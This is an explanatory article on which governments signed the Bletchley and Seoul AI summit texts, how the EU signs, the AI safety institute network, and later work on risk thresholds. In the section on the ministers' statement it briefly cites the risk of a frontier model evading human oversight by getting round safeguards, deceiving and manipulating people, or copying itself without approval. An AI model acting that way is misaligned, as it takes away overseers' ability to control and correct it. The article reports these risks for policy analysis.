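# Who signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI

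## The Bletchley Park lists of November 2023

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, a text for heads of government, on the first day. On the second day, 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, had also produced a long list of governments and a short one. There, 28 countries and the EU agreed to a broad declaration on the opening day, and a group of eleven governments agreed to something narrower on the next.

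At the AI summits, governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the technology's risks and benefits. The host changes each time, and the emphasis tends to change too. Britain's summit was about safety. France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that its scope was broader than that of the first two, with five topics that included the future of work and "innovation and culture". India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028.

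About 150 people came to Bletchley Park, including ministers, company executives and academics. According to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government brought them together to work out next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### What a signatory is

A signatory to any of these texts is a government named in the text as agreeing to it. The texts are political statements that no parliament ratifies and no court enforces.

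Before the UK ratifies a treaty, members of Parliament have a 21-day period in which to oppose it. The government can also reach agreements with other states that are not legally binding, which, according to a UK Parliament guide to procedure, "make political not legal commitments". Australia has a similar category. Its foreign ministry, DFAT, explains in *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* that such a document is meant to embody a political commitment. The EU's own paperwork classes the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summit texts as non-binding instruments.

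Officials used the word "signed" loosely for the Bletchley Declaration, which has no signature block and closes with a list of names under the words "The countries represented were". In its press release of 1 November 2023, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government wrote of countries "agreeing" and "endorsing", while the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke in the same release of an agreement "signed by attendees". A week later, a written ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), described the declaration as "signed by 28 governments".

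The countries listed in the declaration agreed to it, though the heading on its own could be read as introducing a list of attendees. The text uses the first person plural throughout ("we affirm", "we resolve"), and the UK government stated the next day that all the countries attending had agreed to it. At Bletchley, the countries that attended the first day were therefore also the signatories. This may not be true of other summits, so it is worth checking whether any later list shows which countries agreed or only which attended.

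### How the EU signs beside its own members

France, Germany and Italy appear on these lists, and so does the European Union, to which all three belong. The EU's 27 member states have given it the power to make and carry out law in some fields and kept that power for themselves in others. Lawyers call each such area of power a competence.

A note at the foot of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their "legislative or executive competences". The EU therefore counts as a "country" in the text within the limits of its own powers, while France or Germany signs for the matters that remain with it. Official totals usually count the EU separately, as in "28 countries and the EU".

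EU member states count as signatories only if they are listed separately from the EU. Six were at Bletchley in their own right: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 21, including Poland and Sweden, are not signatories, although they did vote on whether the EU should be one. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, held that vote from 27 October 2023 until 17:00 Brussels time on 30 October. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records that every delegation was in favour of endorsing the summit's communiqué "on behalf of the EU".

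The vote was legally required even though the text was not binding. On 28 July 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-660/13 on who may commit the EU to non-binding instruments with outside countries. In *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017), the Council of the EU interpreted the ruling as confirming that negotiating and agreeing such instruments falls within its policy-making powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must therefore seek the Council's approval first.

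Twenty-seven governments approved the communiqué two days before the summit opened, so diplomats had probably negotiated most of the wording before anyone reached Bletchley Park.

The Commission followed the same procedure for Seoul, but more hurriedly. It had learned late that the hosts wanted documents signed, so it covered both negotiating and signing in one request. The Council received the three Seoul texts on 13 May 2024, eight days before the summit, according to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). The draft decision allowed late changes to the wording as long as they did not change the substance of the EU's positions.

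### The declaration of 1 November 2023

The original signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, in the order the UK government printed them, were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, the Republic of Korea, Rwanda, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

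The list names 28 countries and the EU, 29 in total. The current official page also mentions New Zealand, which joined on 23 October 2024, so a count from that page is one higher than the totals reported at the time. The summary of the 1 November 2023 press release refers to "28 countries" including "the US, EU and China", which seems to count the EU as one of the 28, but the list in the same release shows 28 countries plus the EU.

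The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies in response, each according to its own circumstances and laws. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

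The declaration contains little that a government could be caught breaking. Fortune (2023) remarked on the day that it had few firm commitments or tangible measures, because it was the first of its kind and a compromise between rivals with different legal systems. That seems right, and it helps explain why the list of signatories is so long. The clause on policy, for example, calls on governments to build "respective risk-based policies" while recognising that their approaches may differ, which the United States, China and the EU could all accept without changing their existing plans. The broad wording did allow countries that agree on little else in technology policy to agree on a description of the problem, including the passage on catastrophic harm.

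All the countries present supported a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK had commissioned it from a team of academics led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries.

### The eleven governments of 2 November 2023

A much smaller group discussed testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), its statement as chair of that session, lists leaders from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and the Republic of Korea. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

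The eleven governments are the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US), the EU, Australia, Korea and Singapore. All of them had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before. The other eighteen signatories are not on the list. They include India, Brazil, all the African signatories, and China, which did not attend on the second day. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain are also among the eighteen, though the EU is listed.

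The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the eleven "like-minded" countries, Rappler reported. The testing statement similarly refers to governments working with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Aligned interests explain the list better than capabilities do, since Italy was included even though none of the ten companies was Italian. The group looks more like an existing diplomatic club with three invited partners than a gathering of the states where frontier developers had their headquarters.

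The participants discussed who should check a new AI model, and when. Sunak said that until then, only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. The participants accepted that someone should assess a frontier model's risks both before and after its release, and they divided the work roughly as follows.

- Developers have the responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, and to find technical means of reducing the risks that the tests reveal.
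- Governments have an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries. These evaluations should look for capabilities that could endanger national security or public safety, or do serious harm to society.
- Governments plan to invest in their own capacity for testing and research, and to share results with other countries where a developer will release the model, if they can do so safely.
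- Governments also plan to exchange skilled staff and to work towards common testing methods and, in time, common standards.

The second point applies to models "developed in their countries". Eight of the ten companies had their headquarters in the United States, Google DeepMind was in London and Mistral AI was in Paris, so arranging outside evaluations fell mainly to the American, British and French governments. The provisions of practical interest to Australia or Singapore were the third point, on sharing results, and a further clause that keeps governments fully responsible for protecting their citizens from models from abroad.

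In the chair's summary, the UK government described the outcome in stronger terms than the statement supports, writing that the participants had agreed to "state-led testing" of new models before their release. In the statement itself, governments "recognise" a role and "plan" investments "depending on their circumstances", and evaluations are to follow each country's own law. No government took on a duty to test any particular model. According to the summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, but the statement has no provision for a model that does badly. The statement is still much more specific than the previous day's declaration, because it assigns tasks to particular parties and sets a time for the tests.

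The remarks that the UK government collected in *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) suggest that governments differed in how much they meant by agreeing to the statement. Singapore announced a direct partnership between its media and technology regulator and the UK's new AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing advanced models and researching their risks. The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that an American institute would work "in lockstep" with the British one. Germany said only that it was "taking notice" of the institute's foundation and looked forward to exploring cooperation. Australia had just agreed to the statement, but its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, fairly criticised such voluntary commitments, warning that they "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

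Some participants proposed turning the companies' voluntary promises into law, requiring proof that a model is safe before its release, and letting governments test models early in training. The summit settled none of these questions, and the participants agreed to take them up again at the next summits, in Korea and France.

On 1 November the UK government had already announced that the Republic of Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and that France would host the next full meeting in person a year later. The Korean summit took place slightly late, in the third week of May 2024, and was larger than the announcement had suggested. Only the leaders' session was online, with the same eleven governments as the testing statement. Ministers from a much larger group of countries travelled to Seoul for the following day.

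## 21 May 2024: ten countries and the EU sign the leaders' declaration

The seven G7 countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan), the European Union, Australia, Singapore and the Republic of Korea signed the Seoul Declaration. The same eleven governments appear in the Bletchley safety-testing statement of 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists them as the earlier statement did, except that it gives Singapore its full title and puts the UK before the US. Seventeen more countries signed only the next day's ministerial statement.

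The same eleven signatories acknowledge the Bletchley testing statement by title in the first paragraph of the declaration's annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

### The invitations

On 20 May, the day before the leaders met online, South Korea's presidential office told reporters who had been invited. The list included the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, and the heads of the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*. The invited countries, Korea and the EU make up the eleven signatories. The invitations came from both hosts, President Yoon Suk Yeol of Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, according to *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's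 Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

They did not invite China to the leaders' session, although it attended the ministers' session the next day. A Korean official said the invitation "was discussed mainly among those who attended" the Bletchley summit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. Taken literally, this does not explain China's absence, because China had been at Bletchley, as Hughes reported in *UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). So had India, Brazil and fifteen other countries that did not join the leaders in May.

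The explanation works only if the official meant the leaders' meeting on the second day at Bletchley, which China did not attend. The official probably did, since the presidential office had just compared its guest list with November's. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, also concluded in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the hosts had followed the Bletchley invitation list and had again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes reports from some participants on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, which also suited a group that had met before.

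Even on this reading, the official cited a precedent but gave no reason. The British government had put the group together in 2023, and the two hosts kept it for Seoul.

### Who took part in the online session

Yoon and Sunak chaired the session, and the other governments sent either their leaders or a vice-president. Most of the names below come from the participant list in Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. Notices from several governments describe how their leaders took part. A news agency photograph in BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024) shows Yoon listening to the American speech.

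| Government | Representative | Part in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Republic of Korea | President Yoon Suk Yeol | Co-chair; opening and closing remarks |
| United Kingdom | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak | Co-chair |
| United States | Vice President Kamala Harris | Speech |
| Canada | Prime Minister Justin Trudeau | Spoke online |
| Italy | Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni | Video message |
| Japan | Prime Minister Kishida Fumio | Video message |
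| France | President Emmanuel Macron | Participant |
| Germany | Chancellor Olaf Scholz | Participant |
| Singapore | Prime Minister Lawrence Wong | Participant |
| European Union | Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission | Participant |
| Australia | No representative named | Probably absent |

Australia seems to have signed without joining the call. According to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Australia took part "only in the outcome document". The Canadian Prime Minister's office also left Australia out of its description of who attended. The Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), however, includes Australia's leader among the participants. Japan's account is more convincing because it makes a specific exception for Australia, while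 the Italian officials may have worked from the list of signatories. The official participants list, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), does not settle the matter because it includes Australia but covers both days together.

The Seoul Declaration reliably lists who agreed to it, but not everyone who attended, even though its full title refers to "participants attending the Leaders' Session". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the OECD secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, attended, but neither organisation signed.

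The session lasted 102 minutes. Besides the ten government representatives and the two heads of international organisations, the Korean newspaper lists eleven people from business, including Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. With equal speaking time, each would have had less than five minutes, so the leaders can hardly have negotiated a declaration there; officials did that beforehand. The EU's member states had received the texts on 13 May, and Park Sang-wook, the Korean president's chief adviser on science and technology, said on 20 May that the participating countries were still discussing the wording.

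In closing, Yoon said that the Seoul Declaration raised the ministerial agreement reached at Bletchley to summit level. His office called it the first agreement among heads of state. Leaders of the same governments had also met at Bletchley, but that meeting produced a statement by the British chair. In Seoul they issued the agreement in their own name, and it begins "We, world leaders".

### What the leaders agreed

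The eleven signatories declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "inter-related goals" and that international discussions of AI should cover all three. Inclusivity means sharing AI's benefits more widely between and within countries. The Korean hosts had wanted this broader agenda. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of Korea's national security office, said that the Bletchley summit had focused on safety and that the Seoul summit would also cover AI's positive side.

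Critics complained that the extra topics diluted what had made the Bletchley summit distinctive, and CSIS thought the criticism had "some merit". The declaration partly supports this criticism, since only two of its nine paragraphs deal mainly with risk and safety research, while others cover subjects such as gender diversity, environmental sustainability and the UN's development goals. The leaders put most of the detail on safety in the annex.

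They also recognised the importance of "interoperability" between their systems of AI governance, meaning how well different countries' rules work together. The signatories had good reason to ask for compatible rather than identical rules, because the EU had just passed a binding AI Act while the United States was relying on executive orders. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that without some common ground, a company might have to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions.

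In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 drew up the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. All the signatories in Seoul, including non-G7 members Australia, Korea and Singapore, promised to "continue to focus" on putting it into practice. Kishida told the session that the Hiroshima and Seoul efforts complemented each other. The code calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" AI but, as CSIS noted, does not define those words technically, so two governments could both support the code and still disagree about whether a particular model met it.

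The leaders called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", as well as the rule of law, human rights and privacy. That phrase would have been much harder to agree on if the signatories had included China or Saudi Arabia, which both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The wording alone does not show why the group was small, since the hosts were still settling the text after they had chosen whom to invite.

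The declaration does not oblige any government to do anything by a particular date. In it, the leaders "recognise", "support", "advocate" and "aim". They "welcome" their own Statement of Intent but only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made the same day. They promised to include a wide range of others in discussions of AI governance, on the grounds that AI will affect every state.

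### The Statement of Intent

The annex is about the science of testing AI. Its signatories intended to make their technical methods compatible, so that a result from one country's institute would mean something to another's. They listed steps that this "may include":

- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or creating them together
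- setting up shared technical resources for safety research.

Finally, they expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

The British hosts again described the outcome more firmly than the text warrants. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, a press release of the same day, says that the agreement "has committed nations" to work together on launching the network, and that this "will include" sharing information about models. The annex says "may include" instead, and qualifies the clause on information with "as appropriate". CSIS found no specific goals or mechanisms for cooperation in the annex.

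The annex is also weaker on one point than the November testing statement it acknowledges, which provided for tests both before and after a model's release. In Seoul, the same governments praised institutions that make "commercially and publicly available" systems safer, but did not repeat the provision for testing before release. They may have thought that citing the earlier statement was enough.

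Several signatories did not yet have an institute to contribute. The UK and the US had announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission's AI Office) had followed in early 2024. Canada had just budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars for one, and Yoon said at the session that Korea would set one up. The annex allowed for signatories without an institute by referring to "public and/or government-backed institutions", a category broader than AI safety institutes.

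### The network from 2024 to 2026

The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at the Seoul summit. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy were potential members at that point because they had signed the Statement of Intent. In September 2024, Raimondo and the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would instead be the last of the initial members.

The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Their mission statement (2024) lists ten members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Japan, Australia, Singapore, the Republic of Korea, Kenya and the European Commission. They described their work as building on the Seoul Statement of Intent.

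Nine of the eleven Seoul signatories thus became founding members. Kenya, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but was not one of the eleven, was the tenth founding member. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, which the AI Office represents. France has its own seat and also takes part through the EU.

When CSIS described the membership that autumn, France, Kenya and Australia had not set up an institute either, so the lack of one does not explain why Germany and Italy are missing. Signing the Statement of Intent did not automatically make a country a member, and a country could join without having signed it.

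The United States was the network's first chair, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), an announcement by the American National Standards Institute. The network began with three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and risk assessment for advanced systems. For the San Francisco meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced results from a first joint testing exercise, a joint statement on risk assessment, and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

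In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". The UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same.

The American and British governments now explain the network's purpose differently. British ministers present it as a way to build public trust in AI. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation should promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The members have still agreed on testing methods, perhaps because these require less political agreement than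 a common policy would.

They published their first areas of consensus in February 2026. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what question a test is meant to answer before running it, and should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that evaluators should report how uncertain their results are and consider how a model performs in different languages, because safeguards that work in one language may fail in another.

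*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), lists how much evaluators should disclose among the questions the members had not settled. Publishing a test's methods lets others check it, but may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The signatories in Seoul had named sharing information about models as a possible step, and nearly two years later their institutes were still working out what to share. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material, such as data on chemical or biological weapons.

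The network returned to Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed its first best-practice guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities so that a test does not underestimate them. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

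## 22 May 2024: 27 countries and the EU sign the ministers' statement

All ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration signed a second text the next day, as did the European Union and seventeen more countries. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) begins "We, the Ministers of", followed by the names of the 27 countries and "the representative of the European Union". This opening shows that every government on the list agreed to the text, which is less clear from the wording above the Bletchley list.

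| Government | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | – | – |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | – | Yes |
| China | Yes | – | – |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | – | Yes |
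| Indonesia | Yes | – | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | – | – |
| Israel | Yes | – | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | – | Yes |
| Mexico | – | – | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | – | Yes |
| New Zealand | Joined October 2024 | – | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | – | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | – | Yes |
| Republic of Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | – | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | – | Yes |
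| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spain | Yes | – | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | – | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | – | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes | – | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | – | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Countries, without the EU** | **28 at the time, now 29** | **10** | **27** |

### Why some reports say 28

The ministers' list has 27 countries, or 28 signatories with the EU. The UK government's press release of the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, refers to "27 nations" in its summary and quotes the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, on "27 nations and the EU". Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* has "28 countries". That count almost certainly includes the EU, because a Korean news agency's photo caption in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial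 statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) refers to "28 countries and international organizations".

Two governments added to the confusion over the number of signatories. Japan's communications ministry wrote of "27 countries and region" above a list of 28 names. The Australian Government (2024) wrote that Australia took part "with 27 other countries and the European Union", which makes 28 countries plus the EU. That total would fit the Bletchley list, or the Seoul signatories plus China, but it is one too many for the ministerial statement.

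### What changed after Bletchley

Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, 25 signed the ministers' statement in Seoul; Brazil, China and Ireland did not. Mexico and New Zealand, which were not part of the Bletchley Declaration, also signed, bringing the total to 27 countries.

The UK government's page on the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* lists Mexico and New Zealand among the 30 nations that the UK invited to Bletchley. The 27 countries that signed in Seoul are those 30 without Brazil, China and Ireland. This supports CSIS's view that the Seoul hosts reused the Bletchley invitation list. The Bletchley signatories had resolved to broaden their cooperation "with further countries", but six months later no country from outside the original list signed the Seoul statement.

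It is less clear why Brazil and Ireland are missing. The UK government said in its press release that China had taken part in person, but did not mention the other two. Neither appears among the summit's participants, but several other countries seem to have signed without attending, so that alone would not have stopped them from signing. Both stayed involved in the wider process and, like China, still had a representative on the report's advisory panel in July 2025. The EU's signature also partly covers Ireland.

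New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *Issued New Zealand’s government declaration on joining Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* (2024) also gives. In the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Judith Collins, the minister responsible, presented the declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement as a pair. In June, a month after the Seoul summit, she had written a Cabinet paper, published by the business ministry (MBIE) as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It noted that international AI initiatives were "proliferating" and proposed that the foreign ministry advise on which ones to prioritise. The October decision may have come out of that advice, though Collins did not say so. The paper also recommended "light-touch" regulation and no separate AI law, so she evidently saw no conflict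 between that policy and the statement New Zealand had just signed.

Mexico is now the only Seoul signatory that has not joined the Bletchley Declaration.

### Who was in Seoul

The list of signatories does not reliably show who attended. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names 19 governments as "main participants" in the ministers' sessions. It omits nine signatories: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria.

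"Main participants" could mean that the ministry left some out, but two other sources suggest that its list is close to complete. The UK government's list names the same 19 governments plus Italy. It covers both days of the summit, so Italy may be on it only because its prime minister sent a video message to the leaders' session. Asia Business Daily counted 21 delegations at the ministers' session, including the EU and the United Nations. Without those two, 19 remain, the same number as on the Japanese list.

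In the official programme, the UK government said the ministers' session would include representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, but only 27 countries and the EU signed the statement. Thirty countries were invited to Bletchley, so officials probably took the figure from the invitations.

Eight signatories appear on neither list of participants and very probably signed remotely, and Italy may be a ninth. Some could have sent a diplomat whom neither list counted. Remote signing was practical because officials had circulated the text in advance. Of the 19 governments that the Japanese ministry lists, only China did not sign.

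### What the ministers agreed

The ministers were more specific than the leaders about danger. They recognised that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" if it was able to do either of two things:

- give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons
- evade human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

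Neither the leaders' declaration nor its annex mentions severe risks or weapons. In Seoul the larger group of signatories agreed on which capabilities would be most dangerous, whereas at Bletchley the smaller group had produced the more specific text. Saudi Arabia, India and Nigeria accepted the same description as the G7 countries. The severe risks it lists do not include nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, although the Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity as a special concern.

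The ministers recognised their "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries. The phrase comes from the Bletchley testing statement, which eleven governments had agreed to, so 17 more countries now accepted the principle. The ministers also planned to share best practices and evaluation data "as appropriate", and to collaborate on safety testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes or similar bodies. They noted that testing methods should take account of different cultures and languages.

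In the text published by the Australian government, the ministers said that assessments of a model's risk may consider its capabilities, its limitations, its "propensities" (what it tends to do), the strength of its safeguards, how people might use or misuse it, and the larger system it might be installed in. The larger system matters because the same model can be much more dangerous with access to other software than in a chat window.

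On safety, the ministers "recognise", "acknowledge", "plan" and "aim", but do not say "we are committed". They used "committed" for other goals, including easier access to AI resources for small companies and universities, education in AI, and advances that might help with climate change or global health. Anyone who cites the statement as a commitment on severe risks is relying on the British press release, which has "New commitment" in its headline.

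In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders called for protecting "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights, fundamental freedoms and privacy". The ministers also included human rights, fundamental freedoms and privacy, but referred to "our shared values" instead of democratic values and the rule of law. They left out the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which the leaders had promised to keep supporting. The published texts give no reason for these differences.

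### The promise of thresholds

The ministers also planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify severe-risk thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. A severe-risk threshold is the level at which a frontier model's risk would count as severe if nobody did anything to reduce it. The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

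The signatories therefore hoped to have a set of proposals by February 2025, and agreed limits might have come later. Many accounts described a stronger commitment. Computer Weekly titled its article *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, and the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* described the 27 countries as having "committed to setting risk thresholds".

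The 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May had promised a different kind of threshold: the point at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it enough. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would work out where risks become severe. A model could therefore cross the governments' threshold and still be fit for release if its developer added good enough safeguards.

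### What was ready by the Paris summit

The signatories do not seem to have published any joint proposals before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, though they may have exchanged drafts privately. Experts whom the OECD consulted did most of the public work.

The OECD and its partners asked for public comments until 1 October 2024 and surveyed experts that autumn. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Most agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one. They disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold and how many there should be. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not ask directly whether thresholds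 were a good idea, which may have encouraged respondents to assume they were.

Part of the difficulty is that "threshold" covers several different things. The survey distinguished four kinds:

- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.
- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it.
- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
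- A training compute threshold depends on how much computation went into making the model.

The ministers had asked for the first two, a level of risk and a list of dangerous capabilities. Compute is by far the easiest to measure, and the EU's AI Act and a US executive order of the time already used it to decide which models needed extra oversight. But most of the experts agreed that compute alone is not enough to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable.

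The researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024, three months before the Paris summit. According to the OECD (2025), some participants wanted more thought given to whether thresholds suited the problem. Thresholds work well where danger rises sharply beyond a certain point, as with speed limits, but perhaps less well elsewhere. Others pointed out that researchers can try to measure the amount of risk, but how much of it to tolerate is a question of values.

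Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged the Seoul signatories in *AI risk thresholds* to use the summit for "first steps" towards international thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held an expert discussion in Paris. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how people from the nuclear and aviation industries exchanged views with AI companies and the EU's AI Office. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Several participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a number for frontier AI, since the systems are new, keep changing, have many uses, and have few past incidents to count. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began discussing thresholds.

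According to the OECD, the Paris discussions "started this urgent process". The ministers had hoped to have proposals by then, but the work was only beginning.

### What exists now

Governments have still not agreed on any thresholds, though academics have proposed some, for example in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) found no single authoritative set of the kind the Seoul ministers had wanted. Most of the thresholds it found for cyberattacks were in AI companies' published safety frameworks.

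Those frameworks set different thresholds. When Jackson and colleagues compared them, Amazon's threshold was a model that would let a "moderately skilled" person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. OpenAI's highest level included models that could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Magic, a smaller developer, set its threshold at a model that cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. xAI had no cyber threshold yet, only a policy that its models should refuse certain requests. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, a problem that shared thresholds would solve.

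The wording is also hard to apply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, traces current work on thresholds back to the ministerial statement and the companies' commitments in Seoul. It criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify a real concern about biological weapons but give no quantity that an outsider could check. The ministers' phrase, "meaningfully assist", doesn't give one either.

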